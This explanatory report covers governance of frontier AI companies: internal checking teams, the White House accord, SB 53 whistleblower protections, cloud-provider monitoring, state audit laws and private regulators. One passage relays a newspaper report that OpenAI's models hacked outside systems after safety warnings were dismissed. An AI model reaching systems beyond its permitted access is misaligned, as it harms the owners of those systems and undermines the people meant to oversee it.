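Banks and many other large companies divide risk and compliance work using a scheme called the three lines of defense. The teams that build and sell a product are responsible for its risks and run the everyday controls. A separate risk or compliance team sets rules for them and checks their work. Internal auditors, who do neither job, examine whether the whole system works as described and report to the board of directors. Jonas Schuett proposed the same division for AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023).

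Suppose Alder's product team reports that its filter met the target. A compliance officer reads the test requests, finds that most closely resemble the examples used to train the filter, and orders a new set. The filter misses the target on the new set. Months later, an internal auditor reviews the last six releases and finds that compliance staff read the test requests for only two. The board can then ask the chief executive why staff didn't read the rest.

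### The White House accord

The clearest public statement of this design for AI is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The one-page text, which Trump posted on Truth Social, calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". Mascellino (2026) describes each layer in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

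| Layer | What the accord asks for | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks; ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | How much risk is too much |
| Internal checking team | Confirm that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes the problems found | Who leads the team and who can overrule it |
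| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Whom to hire and what access to give |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the other layers, receive their reports, and ensure that the company fixes the problems found | What to do if management resists |

The accord provides for one internal checking team, where a bank would normally have two. The people who design Alder's compliance rules may therefore also judge whether those rules work. A signatory could still set up both teams, and the external auditor might catch what a single team missed. The board committee is probably the most valuable layer, because it gives the checkers someone to report to if the chief executive doesn't want to hear from them.

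The accord sets no penalty and names no enforcer. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the accord leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

The accord could still gain some legal force through California, where the law holds large developers to their own safety frameworks. If a signatory copied the four layers into its framework and then never set up the board committee, the attorney general could seek a penalty. But a company could avoid this by leaving the accord's promises out of its framework.

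The accord also raises a more direct option, stating that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was weighing the idea. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls the reference to future laws vague, and the people involved read it differently. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the pact only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but he did not name any members.

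Congress could not enact the page as it stands, because a statute would have to define what counts as an independent auditor, a working control and a fixed problem. The companies would probably fight hardest over those definitions.

### Who can overrule the checkers

On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu relays the report but doesn't describe the warnings, and a large company receives many warnings that turn out to be wrong. If the report is right, OpenAI had employees who foresaw a danger, and another team of observers would not have helped much unless someone was required to act on its findings.

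A compliance team's independence depends on who appoints its head, who pays the staff and who can overrule them. Suppose Alder's head of product hires the compliance chief, awards the chief a bonus for on-time launches, and can ignore the chief's advice without explanation. Now suppose a board committee appoints the chief and sets the salary, and the head of product can overrule an objection only in writing, with a copy to the committee. Given the same test results, the chief has much less to lose by objecting under the second arrangement.

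The engineers who built a model usually understand it best, so a checking team that keeps its distance from them to stay independent may miss problems that an insider would spot. The team therefore needs access to the engineers' work and enough technical skill to question it.

California's law requires none of this. A large developer must describe how it approaches "instituting internal governance practices" that ensure it carries out its framework. One compliance officer who reports to the head of product could satisfy that wording. New York's requirement for detail might make such a thin arrangement more embarrassing to publish, but wouldn't forbid it.

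Signatories to the EU Code of Practice agree to do more. They commit to assigning responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that it works, and to giving the people responsible adequate resources. American anti-money-laundering rules for banks are more concrete still. A bank's board must approve the compliance program, and the bank must name a responsible officer and arrange independent testing. Legislatures therefore had models to copy if they had wanted to regulate the checking team itself.

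### Whistleblowers under SB 53

SB 53 makes it safer for some employees to take a warning elsewhere after management has dismissed it. Under the text that AGORA reproduces, a frontier developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for certain disclosures or use a contract or policy to prevent those disclosures. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

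The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's work has created a catastrophic risk that puts the public in "specific and substantial danger", or that the company has violated SB 53's rules on frameworks, reports and honest statements. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

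Other employees get narrower protection from California's general whistleblower law, which covers anyone on staff who reports a legal violation to a government agency or a manager. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, SB 53's major success is that it increases the number of safety issues employees can report. For example, even a salesperson at Alder can now tell the state that the company skipped a promised test.

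| Who speaks up | Reports that Alder skipped a promised test | Reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Employee who manages catastrophic risks | Protected | Protected |
| Employee in sales | Protected by the general law | Not protected by SB 53 |
| Contractor who attacks models to find weaknesses | Probably not protected | Probably not protected |
| Outside evaluation company | Not protected against losing Alder's business | Not protected against losing Alder's business |

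It is unclear who belongs to the covered group. LawAI points out that theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident, so anyone who works on information security might qualify. But a court could instead limit the group to staff who deal directly with catastrophic risks. An employee deciding whether to speak up can't know which reading a court will adopt.

The law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries adds to this uncertainty. Engineers can often tell that a safeguard is failing, but few could estimate how many people the failure might kill or seriously injure. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, can cover a danger to one person.

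An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Under the Labor Code section that FindLaw reproduces, the employee must show that the disclosure more likely than not contributed to the retaliation, for example a dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and the company may have to pay a winning employee's legal fees.

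These provisions matter more than the state's fine for retaliation, which LawAI puts at up to $10,000 per violation. That is at most 0.002 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, and one-hundredth of the maximum penalty for breaking SB 53's other rules.

### The anonymous internal channel

Large developers must also provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee who reported each month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, excluding any officer or director accused in the report. This is the closest equivalent in the American state laws to the accord's board layer, and a company can't opt out of it.

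Anonymity may offer little protection in practice. If only eight people saw a worrying test result, a report that mentions it narrows the search to those eight. LawAI notes that the statute doesn't expressly forbid a company from looking for the author. It also doesn't specify who runs the channel, so this could be the company's own lawyers, who owe their duty to the company.

The standards of belief also differ, since an employee may use the channel in "good faith" but the ban on retaliation requires "reasonable cause". An employee who reports an honest hunch could therefore follow the company's procedure correctly and still have no claim under that section if their identity leaks.

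If the employee goes to the attorney general instead, the state may not be able to do much. LawAI finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no violation of law. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymized totals of employees' reports each year, but the reports themselves are exempt from public-records requests.

Research on corporate fraud suggests that employees are still worth protecting. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Among cases where the detector could be identified, employees exposed 17 percent, more than either auditors or the federal securities regulator. Employees were far more active in health care, where whistleblowers can claim a share of the money the government recovers. SB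 53 offers no such reward. An AI safety researcher may also have only a well-founded fear to report, whereas an accountant can often prove that an entry is false.

### The late amendments

Earlier versions of SB 53 protected more people. A California Legislature analysis describes one as protecting "employees and contractors of large developers". In December 2025, Jason Winshell of the San Francisco Public Press traced the narrowing to changes made between September 2 and 5, in the last weeks before the bill passed. Early drafts had also included board members and corporate officers. The experts Governor Newsom had asked for advice also favored protecting contractors and third parties.

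Leaving out contractors is a serious omission because AI companies often hire them to attack models and evaluate safety. The Signals Network, which supports technology whistleblowers, told Winshell that the narrower definition threatened transparency. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had backed an early draft, objected that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to predict damage large enough to meet the law's threshold.

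Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise, arguing that if the law protected too many people, more of them might use it unfairly, and that companies had legitimate worries about trade secrets and being "dragged in public". Scott Wiener, the law's author, emphasized that it protects reports about dangerous practices that may not violate any law, and called that "a very bold new step". Winshell replied that federal laws for aviation, cars and railroads have protected such reports for years.

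The risk to trade secrets is a weaker reason to leave contractors out of SB 53's whistleblower protections than it first appears. The law doesn't expressly protect someone who talks to a newspaper, and contractors' reports to the attorney general could have been exempt from public-records requests, as employees' reports are. Including contractors might have led to more mistaken reports, but officials could have dismissed those without publishing anything.

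Winshell's criticism also overstates one point. A table in the article marks SB 53 as giving no protection before harm occurs, but the statute protects a covered employee who reports a sufficiently grave danger in advance, and any employee who reports a broken commitment, even if no one has been hurt. The article appears to treat the definition of a critical safety incident as the list of things employees may report, when the statute uses it to decide which employees are covered.

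It is unclear who asked for the changes. Wiener said he could not recall many details. His communications director said the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

### Companies that police other companies

Compliance staff and whistleblowers watch their own employer, but a government can also make one company watch another. In *The New Gatekeepers* (2020), Rory Van Loo argues that American agencies have increasingly made the largest companies in the economy act as gatekeepers. Lawyers often use that term for accountants, lawyers and certifiers, who can withhold a service that a wrongdoer needs. Agencies have required Facebook to monitor the privacy safeguards of app developers, Citibank to audit call centers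 for deceptive sales practices, and Exxon to review environmental standards on offshore oil platforms.

An agency first requires the large company to reserve a right in its contracts to inspect its business partners. The company then inspects them and must pressure or punish those that break the rules, ending the relationship as a last resort. This appeals to an agency with few inspectors, since an app developer may fear losing access to Facebook more than a remote chance of a fine.

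Van Loo warns that a badly designed system of this kind creates a large area of unaccountable power. A public agency that closes a business normally has to give reasons and face an appeal, whereas a company can often end a contract with a short email and may do so for commercial reasons.

### What banks report

Banks are the most developed example of private policing. Under American anti-money-laundering rules, a bank must identify its customers, monitor their transactions and file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, a bureau of the Treasury, when it suspects certain crimes. The reporting duty usually applies from $5,000, and the bank normally has 30 days to file after detecting the suspicious facts. It may not tell the customer about the report.

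Suppose a small restaurant that usually deposits $8,000 a week starts depositing $60,000 and sending most of it abroad the same day. The bank's software flags the pattern, and an employee checks whether the restaurant has opened new branches. If the employee finds no innocent explanation, the bank files a report. Federal law protects the bank from a customer's lawsuit over the report but does not excuse any part the bank played in any money laundering.

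American institutions filed about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year, far more than investigators could follow up individually. In a 2018 Bank Policy Institute survey of 19 banks, the median bank heard back from law enforcement on roughly 4 percent of its reports. This figure suggests that many reports have little immediate use, although the institute represents large banks and wants lighter rules, and a report can help an investigator who never contacts the bank.

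In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), Előd Takáts explained why banks might file too many reports of suspicious activity. If the state punishes a bank heavily for missing a criminal but not for reporting an innocent customer, the bank will report almost anything unusual. Investigators then receive more reports and learn less from each one. Takáts's model implies that fines for failing to report can be too high, and that charging banks a small fee for each report could help.

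Large penalties haven't guaranteed good monitoring either. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion after leaving most of its transaction volume unmonitored for six years. A government that relies on gatekeepers therefore still has to check them, and in banking it does this partly through its own examiners.

### What a cloud provider can see

Developers that don't own enough computers to train a frontier model rent them from cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Lennart Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that these providers could help police AI in some of the ways banks help police the use of money. The paper describes four roles for providers: securing the computers and the models on them, keeping records of customers, verifying what customers are doing, and enforcing rules by cutting off service.

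A provider could do much of this without reading a customer's code or data. Its billing records already show how many chips the customer rents and for how long, and it could use them to calculate the customer's total computation. Suppose each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A customer using 50,000 chips performs 2 × 10^19 operations a second and reaches 10^26, the threshold in the state laws, after about 58 days.

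The provider must also distinguish training from inference, the running of a finished model. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange data steadily for weeks. Inference more often uses smaller groups of chips, whose activity rises and falls with demand. Heim and colleagues argue that providers can use such patterns to identify the type of work, though a customer could try to disguise them.

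The customer could hide a run more simply by splitting it between providers. If it rents 30,000 chips from one and 20,000 from another, the two will record 6 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 operations after 58 days. Neither provider's records would show a run above the threshold, so someone would have to combine them to detect it. Training one model across two clouds at once is technically awkward, but a developer could instead start on one and finish on the other.

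Even perfect cloud records would show only that a company had trained a large model, not whether the model was dangerous or the company had kept its safety promises. Cloud checks are therefore most useful for finding developers that have crossed the threshold without telling anyone.

Checks by cloud providers would be least useful for companies that own their data centers, such as Google and Meta, because no outside provider is involved. Conflicts of interest are also likely. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so a provider might have to report a customer that it partly owns and that pays it billions of dollars. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the White House accord, but its four layers would not have required them to check customers.

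### The proposed American rule

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American providers of rented computing to verify the identity of foreign customers, including the real owners of an account, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would have to describe their procedures to the department and certify them every year. If a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could assist malicious cyber activity, the provider would have 15 days to report it. The department planned to define the technical threshold for such models separately.

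The proposal relied on two executive orders. Trump signed the order on identifying foreign customers in January 2021, after foreign hackers had used rented American servers. The reports on AI training came from President Biden's October 2023 order. Trump later revoked Biden's order, removing the original basis for the AI reports, but the 2021 order, which supports the identity checks, stayed in effect. As of early December 2026, Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule.

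The rule covered only foreign customers, so it would not have helped California find a developer in San Francisco. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have filled that gap by requiring operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer renting enough computing power to train a covered model. Operators would also have had to be able to shut down that customer's computing. SB 53 places no duty on cloud providers, so California depends on each developer to recognize that it has crossed the threshold and tell the state.

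## Outside auditors and licensed verifiers

To check whether a developer kept its safety promises, someone has to go beyond a cloud provider's billing data and read the company's test records, question its staff and perhaps rerun some of the tests. Legislatures that don't want to give officials this job can choose among three designs. The developer can hire an auditor, much as a listed company hires an accounting firm. The state can license verifiers and let developers choose among them. Or a self-regulatory organization, an industry body that answers to a public agency, can write rules for its members and check whether they follow them. The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

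| Question | Auditor hired by the developer (Illinois SB 315) | Verifier licensed by the state (California SB 813) | Self-regulatory organization (FINRA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the checker? | Developer | Developer, from organizations the state has designated | Nobody; brokers who deal with the public generally have to join |
| Who pays? | Developer | Usually the developer, at market rates | Members |
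| What does it examine? | Compliance with the law, and internal controls | Risks of a model or system, by methods the verifier proposes | Compliance with securities law and with FINRA's own rules |
| Who reads the report? | Developer and state officials; the public gets a summary and a redacted version | Developer; the state gets a yearly account of the verifier's methods and funding | FINRA's staff; the SEC can inspect their work, and the public sees disciplinary decisions |
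| Who can remove the checker? | Developer, by hiring someone else next year | The state can end the designation; the developer can also hire someone else | SEC |

An auditor who expects to lose a client for reporting bad news has a reason to soften it. If auditors need a license and the state is willing to revoke it, they also risk losing that license by softening their findings. Brokers pay for FINRA, which oversees them, and have representatives on its board, but they can't drop it for being strict.

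### The Illinois audit

SB 315's yearly audit duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A company whose revenue first passed $500 million in 2028 would qualify at the start of 2029 and have until about April 1 to hire an auditor.

The auditor must have demonstrated expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a California analysis that looks at the Illinois law for comparison, adds that the auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work. The audit report must cover:

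- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommended improvements
- the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority over compliance
- the audit's methods and the information the auditor reviewed
- the people who did the work and any conflicts of interest they have

The lead auditor must sign the report. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version of it and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, who can also see the audit reports themselves.

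The review of internal controls may be the most useful part. Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer with the strict framework, ran every promised test last year, but only because one conscientious engineer kept reminding everyone. An auditor who checked only compliance would find nothing wrong, but one who also reviewed the controls would ask whether the tests would still be run if that engineer went on leave.

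An auditor could conclude that Alder "substantially complied" even if it skipped a promised test before one of its six releases. But the auditor would have to list the skipped test if it was material, and the attorney general could use that entry as the starting point for a case.

Lawyers describe the audit's scope differently. Skadden says it covers the developer's obligations under the Act, while Morrison Foerster refers to the Act's framework requirements. Under Skadden's broader reading, an auditor would also check whether the company had reported the incidents it found, which would be a rare outside check on under-reporting.

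The audit comes too late to stop a dangerous release. If Alder launches a model in February 2028 and its auditor reports in December, the public will have used the model for ten months before anyone outside the company formally reviews the launch. The law gives the auditor no power to delay a launch. The outside audits in the White House accord have the same limitation, and companies have no legal duty under the accord to get them. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, which suggests they didn't expect the audit to interfere much with their plans, although they may also have wanted their competitors to have the same duty.

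### California's registry and designated verifiers

California has started regulating AI auditors before requiring any frontier developer to use one. Governor Newsom signed two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, on September 9, 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because national and international auditing standards were still developing. Nine days later, California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) brought some of the laws' deadlines forward.

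| What the law requires | Deadline in the statute | Deadline in the executive order |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813: the state publishes criteria and application rules for independent verification organizations | January 1, 2028 | May 1, 2027 |
| AB 1405: the state opens a public registry of AI auditors | January 1, 2029 | December 1, 2027 |
| AB 1405: only registered auditors may carry out covered audits | January 1, 2029 | No change |

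Auditors may be able to register up to about 13 months before they have to. A "covered AI audit" is one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems an AI company needs to comply with state law.

The final text of *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires an auditor to tell the client what it examined, what it found, how to fix any deficiencies and what it could not assess. The last requirement makes it harder for an auditor to sign a clean report after a company has withheld important records. The auditor must keep the supporting evidence for ten years.

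Auditors can't take on a client if a financial or business interest would be likely to impair their judgment, and they can't audit their own earlier work. Someone who was responsible for the relevant work at a company must wait 12 months before auditing it. Auditors can't negotiate for a job with the client during an audit. An earlier version of the bill would have barred them from joining the client for 12 months afterward, but the legislature removed that rule. An auditor can now give a company a favorable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

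The Government Operations Agency can investigate a complaint about an auditor, remove the auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to respond, and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants, however, can satisfy the independence and reporting rules largely by following their profession's own standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

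SB 813 creates a more select group, the independent verification organizations. Under the final wording, given in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an applicant must show its qualifications and propose the benchmarks and methods it would use. The agency must consider the applicant's technical expertise and independence from the companies it assesses, and must set up procedures for suspending verifiers for poor work, conflicts of interest, dishonesty or lapses in cybersecurity. A verifier can take payment from the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

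The law expressly makes hiring one voluntary for developers, and an auditor's findings don't routinely go to the state under either law. If a verifier tells Alder that its safeguards are much weaker than it thought, officials may never hear about the report. SB 53 prohibits misleading statements, so Alder would then take a legal risk by publicly claiming that the safeguards work well, but it could instead say less about them.

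SB 813 became weaker as it moved through the legislature. An early version would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have been a defense in injury lawsuits. A later version reduced the defense to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut. By July 2026 the bill had dropped the liability protection and instead created a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have enough expertise in health care, finance, infrastructure and the other fields where companies use AI. That was a reasonable criticism of a commission for all of AI, but it would have been weaker against one limited to frontier models.

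The final law contains neither the protection nor the commission. In a lawsuit, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

Some developers may hire a designated verifier anyway, to reassure customers or to have evidence ready for court. The bigger benefit is that the legislature will already have a list of approved auditors if it later requires audits. Newsom's order asked officials for advice on requiring them, including independent verification of developers' frameworks and risk assessments, and verifiers stationed inside the laboratories. According to the Assembly committee, California's legislators have also dropped independent audit requirements from earlier bills on companion chatbots and health care AI.

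### The company's own framework or an outside standard

An audit can check whether a company did what it promised or whether what it did was good enough. The two kinds of audit can produce opposite results for the same two companies.

Suppose Alder still promises to block 99 percent of harmful requests, and Birch, the developer with the vague framework, still promises "appropriate safeguards". In a new test, Alder blocks 98 percent and Birch blocks 90 percent. The outside standard in this example requires every developer to block at least 95 percent.

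| Company | Result | Audit against its own framework | Audit against the outside standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 98 percent | Fails | Passes |
| Birch | 90 percent | Passes | Fails |

The outside standard gives the public more useful information, because Birch's product is more dangerous. It also removes Birch's incentive to write a vague framework. But someone has to write the standard, and neither Illinois nor California has assigned that job to anyone.

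In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), Aidan Homewood and colleagues examine the more modest kind of audit, in which an outside party assesses whether a company is following its own framework. They argue that these reviews can improve compliance and reassure both outsiders and the company's leaders. They also acknowledge that the reviews cost money, may embarrass the company, and create a security risk by giving more people access to sensitive information.

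Homewood and colleagues break the design of a review into six choices: who conducts it, what information the reviewer sees, how the reviewer judges compliance, what the public learns, how the findings affect development and release, and when the review happens. For each, the paper offers options ranging from minimalist to comprehensive. Illinois gives reviewers fairly broad access to information but does little to connect their findings to release decisions.

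A compliance review is still useful. Many companies' frameworks contain some specific promises, and an auditor can check those before scientists agree on how safe a model should be. An auditor could also tell the public that a framework was too vague to test, although Illinois's list of what a report must contain doesn't clearly require that.

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed an audit that falls between the two kinds. According to the Assembly committee, its plan would require an outside evaluator to see the developer's unredacted risk report, question its staff, test its most capable models and publish a review of the report. The evaluator would state whether it disagreed with the company's main conclusions, especially its estimate of the risk. This would expose Birch's weak reasoning even if no official standard existed, but the company could release the model over the evaluator's objection.

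The draft Great American AI Act would go further than the state laws. Large developers would have to hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year to check their compliance and assess whether their frameworks were adequate, though they would still choose the verifier. A federal center would receive the results and could refer cases to the attorney general.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to choose and pay auditors comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that required highly polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose its own auditor, negotiated the fee and paid it, as large AI developers will in Illinois.

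*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with the state's pollution regulator, covering 473 plants. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new audit system and left the rest under the old one.

| Change | How it worked |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | The plant no longer chose its auditor; the researchers assigned one at random |
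| Central payment | The auditor received a fixed fee from a common fund, so the plant could not bargain over it or withhold it |
| Back-checks | Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and measured the same pollutants at the same places |
| Accuracy pay | In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those from the back-checks |

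Auditors under the old system reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of their readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

The new system made auditors about 80 percent less likely to falsely report compliance. An 80 percent cut from the old rate would leave about 6 false readings in every 100. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the plants under the new rules, so they evidently knew how to measure pollution correctly and did so when it was in their interest.

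Plants under the new system also polluted less. The researchers measured emissions separately at the end of the experiment, so this finding doesn't rely on the auditors' reports. Emissions fell by an average of about 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the usual differences between plants. The worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction, perhaps because they expected the regulator to punish extreme violations once it could see them. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment in its own audit rules.

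The experiment tested the four changes mostly as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. The fixed fee was also higher than what plants usually paid, so some of the improvement may have come from auditors having enough money to do the job. But the experiment was randomized, with independent measurements of both honesty and pollution, which makes it far better evidence than anything available on AI audits.

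A back-check is easier for a chimney than for an AI company, because a second engineer can put the same instrument in the same place a few days later. For a technical AI test, the closest equivalent would be to keep an exact copy of the model and have another team repeat part of the test on it. If Alder's auditor reported that the safeguards had blocked 99 percent of requests, a second team could try 200 new requests and see whether roughly two got through. A second auditor couldn't repeat a judgment about whether a compliance chief has enough authority in the same way, but could review the same interviews and records.

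Random assignment is also less effective because there are so few frontier developers. If three audit firms rotate among five developers, a firm that angers a developer this year is likely to be assigned to it again soon. Random assignment would still prevent the developer from choosing the most lenient firm.

### What Europe's platform audits have found

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an annual independent audit of their compliance. Cooley (2026) compares the Illinois audit with these audits and sees both as a shift away from self-reported compliance.

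The platforms choose their auditors, but the Act has stricter independence rules than California's. An auditor can't sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit, and can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The auditor grades compliance with each duty as positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the auditor recommends changes, the platform has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't.

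Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024. Large accounting firms did much of the auditing, and several reports contained negative findings, so auditors will sometimes criticize a client that pays them. This is encouraging for Illinois, although we don't know how many problems the auditors missed.

The reports were less informative about the Act's broadest duties. An auditor can easily check whether a platform publishes an archive of its advertisements. Judging whether the platform has adequately reduced "systemic risks" to elections or children is much harder, because the Act doesn't define how much reduction is enough. Platforms give auditors their own benchmarks for compliance, and auditors have often relied on them. The result can resemble an audit of Birch, in which the auditor confirms that the company met a standard it set for itself.

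Some auditors also declined to reach a conclusion about duties that the European Commission was already investigating. That caution is understandable, but it leaves readers without an independent view on some of the most disputed questions. The Commission still does its own investigations, one of which led to its €120 million fine against X in December 2025. An Illinois attorney general who waited for auditors to identify every violation would rely on them more than the Commission does.

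### Markets for private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would give private bodies a larger role than auditing. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they propose that governments require AI companies to buy regulatory services from licensed private regulators. The government would decide what results it wanted, and the private regulators would develop their own rules and tests for achieving them and compete for clients. The government would check whether the regulators were achieving those results and withdraw the licenses of those that were not.

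For example, a government might require that no more than one in 10,000 attempts to get help from an AI model with a serious cyberattack succeed. One private regulator might monitor a developer's models continuously, while another might send in teams of hackers every month. Developers would choose the service that met the target at the lowest cost. If the hackers missed too many weaknesses, the government would revoke that regulator's license.

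Hadfield and Clark argue for private regulators on grounds of expertise and speed. A private regulator can pay enough to hire technical experts, invest in new methods and change its rules faster than a government agency. It can also work in several countries at once. These are advantages over an understaffed agency.

The design, however, requires the government to measure results. It could estimate how often requests for help with cyberattacks succeed, but catastrophic risk is as hard to measure here as under the planning laws. If two private regulators each supervise three developers for five years without a disaster, the government may not be able to tell whether one did excellent work and the other was lucky.

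*Both Eyes Open* (2023), by Paolo Bova and colleagues, uses game theory to study how a government should pay private regulators. In its model, paying them only for catching unsafe behavior can backfire. Companies learn to behave well when a regulator is watching closely, so the regulator catches less, earns less and loses its reason to invest in better methods. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding payment when the government finds that they missed something they should have detected. This resembles Gujarat's accuracy pay, and it too works only if somebody can find the missed problem.

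*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version. A developer could submit to a government-authorized private body, which would certify that the company met a heightened standard of care. In return, the company would be protected from tort liability (the duty to compensate people it injures) when customers misuse its models. If Alder had a valid certificate and someone used its model to shut down a hospital's computers, an injured patient could not win damages from Alder for that misuse.

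Ball would have these bodies oversee the whole company, including its internal models and security practices, because developers now change individual models almost every week. The bodies could also pass safety information between companies, which might violate antitrust law if they exchanged it directly. Both are good arguments for ongoing outside oversight, and neither depends on the liability protection.

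The protection gives developers a strong reason to join, but it takes away an injured patient's chance to argue in court that Alder was careless. If the certifier made a mistake, the patient could get nothing from the company best able to prevent the harm. Early versions of SB 813 included a similar bargain, and Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the organization that sponsored the bill. The legislature decided to treat an audit as one piece of evidence, which keeps some of the incentive for developers while letting a court hear the patient's case.

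### Competition for the easiest verifier

Letting developers choose their own verifiers can reward leniency. Suppose three licensed verifiers each charge $4 million for a yearly assessment. One recently delayed a client's launch by two months, another by two weeks, and the third has never delayed anyone. A developer that expects to earn $100 million a month from a new model will prefer the third. The verifiers know this, and the strictest must either relax its standards or lose business.

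California's ban on fees that depend on the result does little to reduce this pressure, because verifiers still want to be hired again the next year. A verifier can receive its full fee for an unfavorable report and never work for that developer again. The state could counter the pressure by suspending lenient verifiers, but it would first have to identify them, and neither California law gives officials a routine way to recheck verifiers' conclusions about a model.

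Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a "race to the bottom." A legislature could, for instance, cancel the legal protection of every company that a disgraced certifier had approved. Developers would then have a reason to avoid the most lenient certifier, although they might also lobby hard to keep the state from disciplining it.

Competition could also make verifiers stricter. A hospital or an insurer might insist on a certificate from the strictest verifier, and a safety-minded developer might want one in order to stand out. This seems most likely when a failure would harm the customer.

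### Self-regulatory organizations

A single self-regulatory organization would prevent developers from seeking out a lenient verifier. Aram Gavoor, of George Washington University's law school, has proposed one for AI. Its members would contribute technical knowledge and money, and a federal agency would oversee it. Unlike an auditor, the organization would write safety rules and could discipline members that broke them.

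FINRA, for example, writes rules for brokers, examines their records, and can fine them or expel them from the industry. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and can review its disciplinary decisions. An organization with the same powers over frontier AI developers could set the 95 percent safeguard standard in the earlier example, test every member against it, and raise it to 97 percent as methods improved.

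There are far fewer frontier developers than brokers. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can expel one without endangering its budget or much of the industry. If six developers funded a similar AI organization equally, expelling one would cut its budget by about 17 percent and could remove one of the country's most important technology companies from the market. Members might also agree on rules that suited their own products and were expensive for smaller competitors to follow.

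The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that securities self-regulation has drifted toward government control. Congress authorized the brokers' associations in 1938 and gave the SEC much more power over their rules in 1975. FINRA, formed in 2007, is private in name but depends on the SEC for most important decisions.

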